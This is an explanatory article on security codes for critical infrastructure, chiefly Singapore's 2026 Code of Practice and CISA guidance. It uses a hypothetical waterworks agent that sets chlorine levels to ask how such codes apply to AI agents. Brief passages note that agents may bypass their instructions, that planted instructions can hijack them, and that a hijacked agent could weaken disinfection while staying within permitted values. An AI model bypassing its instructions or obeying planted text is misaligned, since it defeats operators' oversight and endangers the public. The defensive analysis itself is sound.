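# Critical infrastructure security codes and agentic AI in operational systems

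## Infrastructure codes, control systems and AI agents

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure would disrupt essential services such as power, water, transport or health care. Many governments require the organisation legally responsible for such a system (its owner) to follow a security code, a set of requirements with the force of law or regulation. Public agencies also publish voluntary guidance. The codes differ in style but share a routine in which the owner lists the equipment, records its approved settings, and allows only authorised changes to them.

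An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools. Nobody specifies its actions in advance, and its behaviour can change when someone replaces the model or rewords an instruction, or as its stored memory grows. It is unclear how an agent fits a routine of lists, approved settings and authorised changes. Whether an owner could lawfully and safely run one depends on the details of the plant, the security code and the agent.

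### From sensor to office network

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical processes, as opposed to office information technology (IT). Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a setpoint, the target value, and calculates a correction, which it sends to an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor. The next reading shows the effect. In a waterworks, for example, an analyser might measure the chlorine in the outgoing water. The controller would compare the reading with a setpoint of 1.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L) and speed up or slow down a dosing pump to correct any difference.

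The controller in this loop is a field controller, an industrial computer such as a programmable logic controller. Its program, called the control logic, turns readings and setpoints into physical action. Loops can be nested, with the result of one loop becoming the setpoint of the next. Loops run for as long as the process runs, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

Operators supervise the controller through screens that show the process. They and the engineers can also use these screens to change setpoints and adjust the controller's parameters. When equipment is spread over a region, as with water mains or power lines, a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system connects the sites to a control centre. The control centre polls the field devices at set intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples) and sends them new setpoints when required. The field controllers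 run the local loops themselves.

Engineers usually describe this hierarchy with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels 0 to 5. The descriptions in the table follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and abroad. The waterworks examples are illustrative.

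| Purdue level | What sits there | In a waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine analyser, dosing pump, valves |
| 1: local controllers | Field controllers | The controller that runs the dosing loop |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operator screens | The screen on which an operator sets 1.0 mg/L |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems that oversee a whole site, data archives | Years of stored flow and chlorine readings |
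| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office IT | Maintenance planning, billing, email |

The levels matter for security because owners put barriers between them. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to anything at level 2 or below. Some owners also install a unidirectional gateway, which lets data pass in only one direction. According to CISA, AI in levels 0 to 3 is typically a predictive model trained for a narrow job, such as spotting a failing motor, while language models are typically used in levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant. An agent that only reads exported data can run in levels 4 and 5, but one that adjusts a pump needs a connection through the barriers to the lower levels.

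Engineers may add a safety instrumented system where a failure could injure people. It consists of sensors, a logic solver and actuators, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a predetermined threshold. NIST associates these systems mainly with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear processes. Engineers traditionally kept them physically separate from the ordinary control system so that a fault in one could not disable the other. Some newer products, however, let the two exchange data or combine them in a single device.

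The waterworks equivalent would be a trip that stops the dosing pump when chlorine passes a hard limit, whatever the controller, the operator or an agent has requested. Such a trip is very useful against a mistaken agent, provided the agent has no access to it. Stopping the pump protects customers from too much chlorine, but not from too little.

### Inventory, baseline and change management

An owner who does not know what is on the network cannot protect it, which is why so much security work begins with an asset inventory. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), another joint guide, defines one as an organised, regularly updated list of an organisation's systems, hardware and software. It gives high priority to fourteen fields for each entry:

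- identity and role: asset number, hostname, role or type, criticality, manufacturer, model, operating system and physical location;
- connections and use: IP address, MAC address (the network card's hardware identifier), communication protocols, ports and services, user accounts and logging.

An owner can use the manufacturers and models on the list to look up known vulnerabilities in public databases and see which devices need a patch.

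These fields suit fixed equipment such as a pump controller. An agent would fill some of them, since it runs on a computer with an address and presumably holds a user account. But "model" means the equipment maker's model, and there is no field for an agent's instructions, its memory or the tools it can call. Software version, a medium-priority field, would show a change of AI model if the owner recorded it as a new version. CISA also leaves each owner to decide what counts as an "asset", so an agent might be listed separately, under the server that hosts it, or not at all.

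A baseline records how the listed equipment should be set up. The standard definition is NIST's glossary entry for *baseline configuration*, a written specification of a system that people reviewed and approved on a particular date and can change only through "change control procedures". Security staff also use the word for normal behaviour. OT network traffic suits this second kind of baseline because NIST describes it as more "repeatable, predictable, and designed" than office traffic. If a controller has exchanged the same messages with the same server every five seconds for years, a message from anywhere else stands out.

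Change management is the process by which an owner identifies, authorises, carries out and checks a change. It is slow in OT because the supplier and the owner both need to test software updates thoroughly, the owner has to plan any outage days or weeks ahead, and the system may need revalidation afterwards. NIST advises owners to set up procedures for changes to control logic, because badly tested or malicious logic could disrupt the industrial process. CISA asks owners to update their inventory whenever they add or remove a device, even in an emergency.

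Some field controllers have a physical key, which NIST advises leaving in the "Run" position unless someone is programming the device. In that position, the controller keeps controlling the process, but a person has to turn the key to change what it does.

This routine works well for equipment that stays as installed. NIST estimates that OT components commonly last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office IT. Between changes, the inventory and baseline stay accurate without upkeep, and changes are rare enough for a competent engineer to review each one. The routine assumes that equipment will behave the same way unless someone changes its configuration.

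### What an AI agent consists of

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 with CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The paper defines an agentic AI system as one containing one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. The model is typically a large language model, the kind that also powers chatbots. Unlike chatbots, agents accomplish loosely specified objectives, act without continuous human intervention and form long-term plans. Some can create further agents to handle parts of a task.

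Five parts of such a system bear on the codes:

- The model turns the information in front of it into a decision about what to do next.
- The instructions state the goal and the limits. The agencies' example of a goal is "minimise downtime for this server".
- Tools are the software interfaces through which the agent looks things up and acts, for instance a function that sends a setpoint to the SCADA server.
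- Memory holds what the agent has stored from earlier work.
- Privileges determine what other systems will allow the agent to do.

A learning controller is a narrower kind of system, a control program that engineers train on data to choose its actions, usually for one task and without a language model. CISA's definition of AI agents covers some learning controllers because it includes software that initiates autonomous actions using various kinds of machine learning. The distinction is still worth keeping because a learning controller with fixed weights and a few sensor inputs is much closer to an ordinary controller than to a language model with memory and tools.

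Complaints that agents are "unpredictable" tend to lump together three kinds of variation, and an owner has different means of dealing with each.

An agent's actions can vary while it runs, even if nobody has changed anything. ASD's ACSC explains that identical prompts may lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the text it is given, or changes in its surroundings. The randomness is usually deliberate. CISA notes that engineers build it in so that a language model does not always give the same response to the same input. An owner can limit and monitor the agent's actions but cannot list them in advance.

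The agent's instructions, memory or tools can also change. A supervisor might reword the goal after a customer complains about the taste of the water, or a supplier might release a new version of a tool. An owner can put instructions and tools under version control, like other configuration files. Memory is harder to manage because it can grow as the agent works, so the configuration on Friday may differ from Monday's without anyone deciding to change it.

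Finally, the model can change when the owner or the supplier replaces or retrains it. A model update may alter the agent's behaviour everywhere at once, but it is probably the easiest of these events to fit into change management because, like a firmware update, it has a date, a version number and somebody who released it. If the supplier hosts the model, however, the owner needs a contract that gives it control over when updates happen.

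An agent can also get worse without being changed. CISA warns of model drift, in which a model loses accuracy because its input data no longer resembles its training data. New pipework or an unusually hot summer could cause drift in a waterworks model. The configuration record would still be correct, but the owner could no longer learn much from it about the model's performance.

### A waterworks with an agent

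In a hypothetical example of this difficulty, a water utility runs an agent that manages its pumps and its chlorine setpoint, normally 1.0 mg/L. The agent reads flows, water temperature, reservoir levels and electricity prices. The utility has instructed it to keep the reservoirs full enough, maintain enough chlorine in the water all the way to the most distant tap, and avoid pumping when electricity is expensive. The utility could give the agent any of four levels of authority.

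| Level | What the agent may do | Who alters the plant | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read data and advise | The operator | A read-only copy of plant data |
| B | Propose a specific change | The operator, by approving it | Data, and a queue for proposals |
| C | Write setpoints, for chlorine between 0.6 and 1.5 mg/L | The agent | Permission to write to the SCADA system |
| D | Edit control logic | The agent | Permission to program field controllers |

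Level A changes little in the existing routine. The agent can work in the office network on exported data, behind a one-way gateway if the owner wants one, and a bad recommendation does harm only if an operator acts on it. Level B keeps a person between the agent and the plant, which protects the plant as long as the operator has the time and knowledge to refuse the agent's proposals.

At level C the agent acts on the process itself by choosing the setpoint for the dosing loop. The loop still compares readings with the setpoint as before. The agent can choose any value between 0.6 and 1.5 mg/L without fresh approval because somebody approved that range in advance. Some codes allow this kind of advance approval and others do not. Where the limits are enforced matters as much as their values. The agent may not follow an instruction to stay below 1.5 mg/L, but a check in the field controller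 that rejects any higher number will hold even if the agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over.

Level D removes that protection, because an agent that can edit control logic can also edit the check, either intentionally or as a side effect of another improvement. Only a safeguard the agent cannot change, such as a separate trip on the dosing pump, would still constrain it.

The first problem with authorising changes one at a time is their number. An agent that writes a chlorine setpoint every five minutes makes 288 writes a day, or 105,120 a year. If an operator at level B took two minutes to review each proposal, approvals for this one setpoint would take 9.6 hours a day, more than a full shift. In practice the operator would start approving proposals without reading them. The utility could limit the agent to one proposal an hour, and 24 a day would be manageable, but it would lose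 some of the quick adjustment for which it might have wanted an agent. A procedure that requires days or weeks of planning for each change would be unworkable at either rate.

### What counts as approved logic

A good objection to this arithmetic is that ordinary controllers also act all the time without a ticket for each action. A dosing controller that corrects its pump once a second makes 86,400 adjustments a day, 300 times as many as the agent. Nested loops and supervisory controllers also routinely write setpoints automatically. Owners accept this because engineers reviewed, tested and approved the control logic once, and each later action only carries out what they approved. On this view, the agent's 105,120 writes are irrelevant, and the owner should approve the agent once, as it did the controller.

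The reply refutes the view that every write must be a change, but it doesn't settle what exactly the owner would be approving. A conventional controller's logic is a program that an engineer can read. Given the same readings, setpoint and internal state, the program produces the same output, and it stays the same until someone reprograms the device. Approving the program therefore nearly amounts to approving the behaviour. With an agent, the owner could approve any of several things in place of the program, but each lacks something the program has.

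A model's weights, the numbers produced by training, are stored in a file. The owner can verify that this file has not changed, but nobody can tell from it how the agent will run a waterworks. An engineer can read and approve all of the agent's instructions, but they do not determine what it does. ASD's ACSC warns that agents may even bypass system-level instructions in pursuit of an objective.

An owner might instead test the model version, instructions, tools and memory together and approve them as a bundle. This comes closest to approved logic, and it would be workable for an agent with a fixed model and frozen memory. If the memory keeps growing, however, the agent in service soon differs from the one that passed the test. Even with everything frozen, a test covers only the situations the testers thought of, and any remaining randomness means a second run may give a different result.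 Engineers cannot read the logic of learning controllers either, but those controllers have narrow inputs and outputs, which leave far less to test.

The last candidate is the approved range together with the ordinary software that enforces it. An engineer can read that software and test it exhaustively, and it does not matter how the agent arrives at its numbers. For a single chlorine setpoint, this is the most convincing answer of the four, but it does not restrict how the agent behaves inside the range. An agent could jump between 0.6 and 1.5 mg/L every five minutes without breaking the rule. The weakness is greater with several pumps, because each can stay within its own limits while together they drain a reservoir. A range is also of little use at level D, where the agent produces control logic that someone would have to review as such.

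So the controller comparison supports level C for tasks where engineers can express the danger in a few enforceable limits, but its support for other tasks is much weaker. The codes were written when approving a system's configuration nearly amounted to approving its behaviour.

### Five questions for every code

If an AI agent counts as an asset, the utility must list it and specify which components the entry covers. An entry for the server alone would not record a rewritten instruction or a new tool. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the utility may have no device of its own to list.

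An AI agent that edits control logic is surely making a change, and a model update appears to be one too. A setpoint write at level C might count as a change or as normal operation, depending on how a code defines the term. Drafters thinking of pumps and servers had little reason to consider whether growth in an agent's memory is a change.

What identity and privileges may an AI agent hold? Staff in OT environments sometimes share credentials, and NIST notes that operators of many systems stay logged in continuously. If an agent used such an account, the log would not distinguish its writes from an operator's. The 2026 guidance recommends giving each agent a separate identity with its own keys, but a code may recognise only human users and devices, or may require training and background checks that software cannot undergo.

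Monitoring may be unable to tell an agent's normal behaviour from an intrusion. NIST suggests teaching OT staff to recognise signs of trouble that include "process changes that are not being performed by the operator", but an agent at level C makes such changes routinely. The baseline would have to include the agent's writes, and a wide baseline could let an intruder do more without being detected. An attacker who captures the agent uses its real identity and permissions. A setpoint of 0.7 mg/L might then reflect cold water and low demand, or an attempt to weaken disinfection without setting off an alarm.

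The owner answers to the regulator for the error, because a code places its duties on the owner. CISA also states plainly that humans are responsible for functional safety. This does not settle who inside the utility should have caught the error, or what the owner can recover from a supplier whose model update caused it. ASD's ACSC points out that when several agents share a task, fragmented logs and opaque reasoning can make it hard to find which component or design choice went wrong. The owner will still have to explain why the chlorine fell to 0.6 mg/L, even if it cannot reconstruct the cause.

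## Singapore's 2026 Code of Practice

Singapore's Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure sets minimum security requirements for the computer systems behind the country's essential services. The Commissioner of Cybersecurity, who also heads the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, issued the current edition on 29 July 2026 to replace one from July 2022. The agency paid close attention to AI when it revised the Code, but mainly as a tool for attackers. An infrastructure owner who wants to run an AI agent must apply clauses written for ordinary software, accounts and controllers.

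### Whom the Code binds, and from when

The Code binds the owners of systems that the Commissioner has designated as critical information infrastructure (CII). These systems come from eleven sectors. *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026) lists them as water, energy, health care, finance, telecommunications, media, government, security and emergency services, and air, land and sea transport, which count as three. The Code would apply to the waterworks with the chlorine agent if the Commissioner had designated its control system.

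Stephenson Harwood's *Singapore's CSA issues updated Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two editions, traces the duty to comply to section 35A(6) of the Cybersecurity Act 2018. Section 15 of the Act also requires owners to undergo a cybersecurity audit, so a utility that uses an AI agent should expect an outside firm to ask which clauses it has applied to the agent. The Commissioner can also issue written directions and request documents such as threat-hunting and incident reports, which the owner must hand over within 30 days.

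The Code took effect on the day of issue, but most of the new obligations start on 29 July 2027. Existing owners have until 31 December 2027 to obtain the highest tier of the Cyber Trust mark, a Singaporean certificate of good security practice, and newly designated owners have 24 months. Stephenson Harwood does not list change management among the key amendments, so the change management rules presumably carried over from 2022 and already apply.

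### What changed from 2022

The amendment that drew the most attention makes the whole board accountable for cyber risk. Under the 2022 edition, Lee explains, an owner needed at least one board member who understood that risk. Board members must now take cybersecurity training every year and receive a threat briefing every six months. They must also maintain a documented framework that states how much cyber risk the organisation will accept and the longest outage it can tolerate.

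For an owner with an AI agent, the extension of the Code to "interconnected systems" probably matters more. These are systems that the owner owns, operates or controls and that connect to the critical infrastructure but are not part of it. The mandatory requirements of 2022 covered only the designated system. According to Stephenson Harwood, attackers increasingly exploited less-monitored adjacent systems, so the new edition applies seven categories of control to them: asset management, ordinary accounts, privileged accounts, network segmentation, system hardening, patching, and monitoring.

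The 2022 edition often would not have covered an agent in the office network that reads plant data. From July 2027, the agent's server will very likely count as an interconnected system, even if the agent only gives advice.

The Cyber Trust mark addresses AI more directly. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA’s Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape* (June 2026) reported that the certification had included mandatory AI security requirements since 2025. The Code makes the certificate compulsory, so owners face some binding requirements about their own AI. However, the certificate assesses security practices across the whole organisation, so it is a poor substitute for a clause on what an agent may do to equipment such as a pump.

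### Attackers' AI and owners' AI

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure to be Updated* (2026) attributes the update to two threats. The first is attackers' use of AI, which has let them work faster and at greater scale since 2022. The newest models also help them find vulnerabilities sooner, which leaves defenders less time to fix them. The second is patient, well-resourced intruders such as UNC3886, which targeted all four of Singapore's major telecommunications operators.

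When announcing the Code, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, described an attempted attack on a waterworks in Monterrey, Mexico, documented by the security firm Dragos (*Keynote address by Minister Josephine Teo*, 2026). An attacker with no knowledge of OT used commercial AI tools to get into the utility's office network, find a server connected to the SCADA environment, research the supplier's documentation and generate login credentials for an automated attack. The attempt failed. An agent on the office network with permission to write setpoints would have given the attacker a much shorter route to the plant.

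The agency also knows that owners are deploying AI themselves. In its June statement, it said that AI systems in critical infrastructure "are also becoming attractive targets". But it responded with guidelines, including an addendum on agents that Baker McKenzie (2026) notes is voluntary.

Officials have encouraged owners to use AI mostly for defence. In March 2026 Tan (2026), a senior minister of state, said in *Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How at the Committee of Supply Debate* that the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore would work with owners to test AI in their cybersecurity operations. A sandbox that followed in July pays up to 70% of the cost of projects in areas such as penetration testing and code scanning, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore to hold CII boards accountable as AI reshapes OT threat landscape*. A utility presumably could not use the money to try out an agent that sets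 chlorine levels. The agency has discussed agents more broadly with owners, though, in a tabletop exercise on agentic AI held with Google. Critical infrastructure leaders took part, and the agency's *Press Releases* carried the outcome on 15 October.

Neither the agency's list of key changes nor Stephenson Harwood's comparison includes a requirement specific to AI that an owner runs. The announcements also do not explain how the existing clauses apply to agents, so applying them is a matter of interpretation for now.

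### Listing the agent

Both the definition of "CII asset" and the inventory requirement in clause 4.1.1 cover software. An agent inside the designated system is software, so the owner has to list it. This is stricter than CISA's inventory guide, which lets each owner decide what counts as an asset.

The clause has no field for the model version, instructions, tools or memory. A utility could enter "chlorine optimisation software" with a location and a responsible person, and an auditor might well accept it. The entry would still be accurate after someone replaced the model and gave the agent three new tools.

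For an agent outside the designated system, the inventory of interconnected systems requires somewhat more useful information. Stephenson Harwood lists, among other fields, each asset's critical functions, its dependencies and connections with other systems, its outsourced service providers and the cloud services it uses. The inventory should therefore show whether a supplier hosts the model. The dependencies field could also include the agent's tools, at least those that connect to other systems. The inventory has no obvious place for the agent's instructions or memory.

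An owner can record more than the minimum and would be wise to. A version number for the instructions takes almost no effort to record, and without one the owner would struggle to show, under the change management rules, that nobody had altered them.

### What "all changes" covers

Clause 3.8.1 requires change management for "all changes", but the Code has no binding definition of a change. Its only description of one is in a preamble, and clause 1.2.7 makes preambles non-binding.

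The broadest reading of the clause would make each of the agent's 288 daily setpoint writes a change that needs its own authorisation. That reading is too broad, because it would also cover every setpoint that an operator or a nested control loop adjusts. A more sensible reading treats altering how a system is set up as a change, and using the system as set up as operation. An auditor would probably also consult the preamble, whether or not it is binding, but the owner could not rely on it in a disagreement with the auditor.

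Clause 10.3.5 forbids unauthorised changes to a field controller's programme code or input values, and a setpoint is plausibly an input value. An agent's setpoint changes might therefore need authorisation even if clause 3.8.1 does not cover them. The owner's best argument is that it authorised every value from 0.6 to 1.5 mg/L when it approved the range.

Clause 10.3.4, which deals with valid input ranges, supports this answer. A range would have little purpose if somebody had to approve each value inside it separately. However, a valid range defines only which values the controller should accept, not who may send them. An auditor could agree that 0.7 mg/L is a valid setpoint and still ask who authorised the agent to choose it. The utility would therefore do well to put the agent's introduction through change management and record in the approval that this agent may write this setpoint within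 these limits.

The same approach works for instructions and tools. A supervisor who rewords the agent's goal changes the system's configuration, so the owner should authorise and record the new wording as it would a change to a configuration file.

The agent's memory is harder to classify. If the agent remembers that customers complained at 1.2 mg/L and afterwards avoids that value, the stored note has altered the plant's operation much as a new instruction would. The utility could argue that memory is data, like its archive of flow readings, which grows every day without anyone's approval, but the archive does not control the plant. The safest course under "all changes" is to freeze the memory and have an engineer review new entries, say once a month, before the agent can use them. The owner would lose some of the learning it had hoped for.

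### Model updates and security tests

Under any sensible reading of clause 3.8.1, a model update is a change. If the supplier replaces a hosted model without notice, the owner unknowingly breaches the clause, so the owner needs contractual control over updates to comply.

It is less clear whether an update is also a "major system change", which would trigger new security testing under clauses 5.14.4 and 5.15.2. The case for calling it major is that the model makes all of the agent's decisions, so replacing it can change the agent's behaviour in every situation at once, which few software upgrades do.

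However, an update may leave everything a conventional security tester examines unchanged, including the server, open ports, accounts and permissions. A tester who looks for ways into the network would then learn little from repeating the work, and nothing about whether the new model handles a hot week in April better or worse than the old one. If the supplier released a new version every month, the utility would also have to pay for twelve rounds of tests a year.

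The second argument is sound but incomplete, because models have security weaknesses of their own. An attacker can plant instructions in a document or message that the agent reads, and some models follow them more readily than others. An update could therefore make the agent easier to hijack even if it opened no ports. At level C, it is reasonable to treat a new model as a major change and to test it against planted instructions as well as conventional attacks. For an agent that only advises, an ordinary change record would probably be enough. The agency could sensibly settle this question in the technical guidance it has promised on penetration testing, attack simulation and threat hunting.

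Prompt patching can conflict with full testing. Stephenson Harwood reports that owners must apply security patches to interconnected systems "in a timely manner", with compensating controls where they cannot do so immediately. A model update that fixes a security weakness is both a patch and a change. Waiting for full tests leaves the weakness open, but installing the update at once lets an untested model make decisions. A sensible compensating control would be to drop the agent from level C to level B until the tests are complete.

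### Accounts for software and access for suppliers

Clause 5.1.1 says an owner may authorise access for "processes", not only people and devices, so an agent can have its own account in Singapore. Clauses 5.2.1 and 5.3.1 set the rules for ordinary and privileged accounts.

As Stephenson Harwood describes them, the rules for interconnected systems fit an agent fairly well. Each account may have only the privileges its functions require. The owner must review all accounts, including application accounts, at least once every 12 months, and staff may not share privileged accounts. An agent that used an operator's privileged login would break the last rule and also make the logs confusing.

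Multi-factor authentication is harder to apply to an agent. Clause 5.7.2 requires it, and Stephenson Harwood notes a new requirement to use it for privileged accounts on interconnected systems. Users must prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with a password and a code from a phone. An agent can hold two secrets, but if both are stored on the same server, an intruder who controls the server can use both. An operator could instead log in with a phone each morning and let the agent work in the open session, but the agent would then act under the operator's name all day, which defeats the purpose of a separate identity.

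A better arrangement is to avoid privileged access altogether. The agent could have an ordinary application account that can send only one kind of message, a chlorine setpoint, to one server inside the plant. An auditor might still consider this account privileged, since the message alters a physical process. But the case for treating it as unprivileged is much stronger than for an account that can program controllers.

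Clause 5.1.3 creates a different obstacle for suppliers by requiring outside parties to be on site and supervised. If the model runs on the supplier's computers and sends setpoints to the waterworks, the supplier's system is acting on the plant remotely, with nobody from the utility present. As long as the supplier can alter the model, its staff can also influence the plant remotely, which the clause seems intended to prevent. This weakens any argument by the utility that it has only rented software and that no supplier employee ever logs in. An owner can avoid the dispute by running the model on its own computers and having the supplier's engineers install updates on site under supervision.

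### Agents in the office network or the cloud

Clause 5.6.3 governs network connections, and clause 10.2.1 provides for a one-way flow of data, usually out of the plant. This doesn't limit an advisory agent, which needs only the exported data.

A level B agent can also work in the office network if the operator enters its proposals into the plant's system by hand. With one proposal an hour, an operator would read a value such as "0.9 mg/L" on the office screen and type it into the plant's screen 24 times a day. This is dull work, but the operator has to look at each number. An electronic queue that put proposals straight into the SCADA system would need a path back into the plant, which the owner would have to justify.

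At level C the agent has to send its own setpoints, so running it in the office network conflicts with a one-way flow. The obvious remedy is to move the agent to a server inside the plant, close to the SCADA system. That server would be hard to describe as merely interconnected, because the agent helps control the process, so the owner should expect the full requirements for critical infrastructure to apply. The owner would also need a model small enough to run on local hardware and a controlled way to bring in updates.

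A cloud-hosted agent faces these difficulties and a few more. Owners must monitor and block unauthorised outbound connections from interconnected systems, so even a level A agent that sends plant data to a supplier's model needs an approved connection. Singapore is also preparing a separate Code of Practice for critical systems hosted in the cloud, with companion guides for Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore planned to launch it in the second half of 2026, but announced no launch in its press releases between 13 October and 13 November. Owners therefore have good reason to wait until they have seen the new rules before giving a cloud-hosted agent any power over the plant.

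### What counts as normal behaviour

Clause 6.2.2 covers monitoring in general, and clauses 10.4.4 and 10.4.5 cover it for OT. Owners compare activity with baselines, which they must review at least once a year. A yearly review is reasonable for equipment that stays as installed, but an agent's model may change several times in a year and its instructions many times, so its baseline could be useless within months.

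"At least" allows more frequent reviews, so the owner can tie the review to the change record. Whenever the utility approves a new model or instruction, it would run the agent for a while at level B, record what it proposes, and adopt that record as the new baseline before letting it write again. A baseline of "any setpoint from 0.6 to 1.5 mg/L" would be too broad to be useful, because no setpoint within that range would raise an alarm. "Usually 0.9 to 1.1, with lower values only when the water is cold" would catch more but also produce false alarms.

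Many owners would have to start from nothing. Robert M. Lee, the head of Dragos, estimated at the July forum that about 95% of the world does not look into its OT networks, Computer Weekly reports. Teo similarly complained that most OT environments "remain opaque" and that owners often discover an attack only when operations seem wrong. An agent would make that sign less reliable, because staff who are used to setpoints moving for reasons they cannot see will be slower to suspect an intruder.

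The Code also requires an owner, if the Commissioner asks, to facilitate the deployment of agency-supported detection systems in designated parts of its network. Such a system could learn that the agent's server sends a setpoint every five minutes and detect when another machine sends one. It would have much more trouble detecting an attacker who had taken control of the agent itself and sent only permitted values.

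Suspicious activity in interconnected systems must now be reported to the agency. Previously, only incidents affecting the critical infrastructure itself had to be. A utility that cannot tell whether an AI agent has been hijacked or has just made an odd decision will either send the agency many false reports or fail to report a real attack. The yearly exercises that the Code requires would be a good time to practise telling the two apart. Stephenson Harwood notes that the exercise scenarios should draw on methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of threats that includes spoofing, tampering and gaining extra privileges. A scenario in which an attacker hijacks an AI agent that controls chlorine dosing could involve all three.

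### Limits outside the agent

The Code's engineering clauses on fail-safes (10.2.4), interlocks (10.3.3) and valid input ranges (10.3.4) considerably help the owner of a bounded agent. These controls make sense for any plant, with or without AI, because operators make typing errors and sensors break. They also set limits that a level C agent cannot get past by argument or calculation, which is the most important safeguard for such an agent.

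The range check is the simplest, and it blocks a chlorine setpoint of 5 mg/L whether the setpoint comes from a tired operator, an agent or an intruder.

An interlock prevents an action unless some condition holds. For example, it might keep the dosing pump from running when no water is flowing past it. Interlocks also partly solve the problem of several pumps that each stay within their limits but together drain a reservoir. An engineer can make the controller stop the outgoing pumps below a certain reservoir level, whatever commands led there, but someone has to have foreseen that the pumps could together drain it.

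A fail-safe covers the case where the agent stops working or sends nonsense. The dosing controller could return to 1.0 mg/L after 15 minutes without a valid setpoint. A fixed default is better than the last value received, which may be wrong.

These measures don't ensure that the agent makes good choices. An agent could hold chlorine at 0.6 mg/L all summer to save money without triggering any of them. Operators would have to notice the low chlorine in water samples, or engineers would have to limit how long the setpoint may stay low.

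### Who answers for the agent

Responsibility is the clearest of the five questions in Singapore, because the duty to comply falls on the owner. Key provisions of a 2024 amendment to the Cybersecurity Act came into force on 31 October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore explains that the amended Act keeps owners responsible even as they adopt new technologies and business models such as cloud computing. A utility that rents its agent from a supplier is surely in the same position. It may have a contractual claim against the supplier, but it still has to answer to the Commissioner.

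The new edition makes it harder for anyone inside the organisation to disclaim responsibility for an agent. Owners must set out in writing which senior managers investigate incidents and which have authority over "cyber risk trade-off decisions". Letting software choose the chlorine setpoint to lower electricity bills is clearly such a decision. Senior managers must also promptly inform the board of any material change to the organisation's cyber risk. Moving an agent from level B to level C seems to qualify, because an intruder who takes control of it would then have direct influence over the plant.

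The board could use its statement of acceptable risk to limit what agents may do. The Code has no such provision, but a board that approved the statement without ever discussing the agent will find that hard to explain after an accident.

### Asking for a waiver

Clause 1.6 provides for waivers, which an owner might seek if its agent cannot meet a particular requirement. Waivers best suit clauses whose purpose the owner can serve by other means. For example, a utility might ask to exempt one application account from multi-factor authentication, and in exchange limit that account to sending chlorine setpoints from one server and log every message. The Commissioner could judge such a request without forming a view on agents in general.

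A request to exempt an agent from "all changes" would be much weaker, because it would remove the control the owner uses to know which agent it is running. The utility would do better to argue that writes within an approved range are already authorised, and to request a waiver only if the agency disagrees.

Waivers are a limited way to allow AI agents into operational systems. A waiver removes a duty without setting a new rule, so it cannot add a missing model-version field to an inventory. It also applies to one owner's circumstances, so other utilities could not safely rely on it. Waiving one clause of the Code would still leave the owner's other duties under the Act in place, because the Code operates in addition to them.

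### How much authority an agent could have

The table applies these clauses to the four levels of authority. All four verdicts are interpretation, with no official ruling behind them.

| Level | Could an owner run it under the Code? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A: advise | Yes | An inventory entry for the agent's server, and data that leaves the plant one way |
| B: propose | Yes | A person who really decides, and no unapproved path back into the plant |
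| C: write setpoints | Probably, in a narrow form | Advance authorisation of the range and the agent, hosting inside the plant, limits in the field controller |
| D: edit control logic | No, unless a person authorises each edit | The ban on unauthorised changes to programme code |

Level A raises few legal problems, although from 2027 it will involve more paperwork than many owners expect for a tool that only reads data. Level B is both lawful and safe because an operator makes the change. If the operator approves 288 proposals a day without reading them, the records may look perfect, but an auditor who checked how long each approval took would have reason to doubt that the changes were really authorised.

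At level C, the decision depends on whether the owner may authorise a range instead of individual values. The better reading is that it may, because clause 10.3.5 forbids only unauthorised changes and the Code's own use of valid input ranges implies that values will vary within them. An agent with a fixed model, frozen memory, its own restricted account and one setpoint would have a good chance of satisfying an auditor. That chance falls quickly if the model runs in a supplier's cloud or the agent's memory grows without review. A utility should still ask the agency before relying on this reading, because "all changes" is broad enough to support a refusal.

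Level D conflicts with clause 10.3.5, which names programme code explicitly. The argument from ranges does not help, because nobody can list the acceptable versions of a program in advance as they can list acceptable chlorine levels. An owner could try to authorise "any improvement that passes our tests", but this would let the agent decide what to change, and it might alter the interlocks and range checks that make level C tolerable. A waiver is conceivable for a test rig that has no connection to the water supply. On a working plant, the lawful version is a form of level B, in which the agent drafts new control logic on a separate computer and an engineer then reviews it, tests it and loads it into the controller.

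## Guidance from CISA and its partner agencies

CISA mostly advises the private owners of US critical infrastructure. It publishes recommendations and offers assessments that owners may decline, whereas Singapore's Commissioner of Cybersecurity can issue written directions. Binding rules for the US power grid come from another body. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry coalition asked CISA in October 2026 for mandatory OT rules, though only for equipment that federal agencies own.

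Two of CISA's joint guides are directly relevant to AI agents in infrastructure: the December 2025 principles for AI in OT and the May 2026 guidance on agentic AI. Nine agencies from seven countries signed the December principles. CISA and its partners state in the disclaimer that the document does not "impose requirements, mandate actions, or override existing legal or regulatory obligations".

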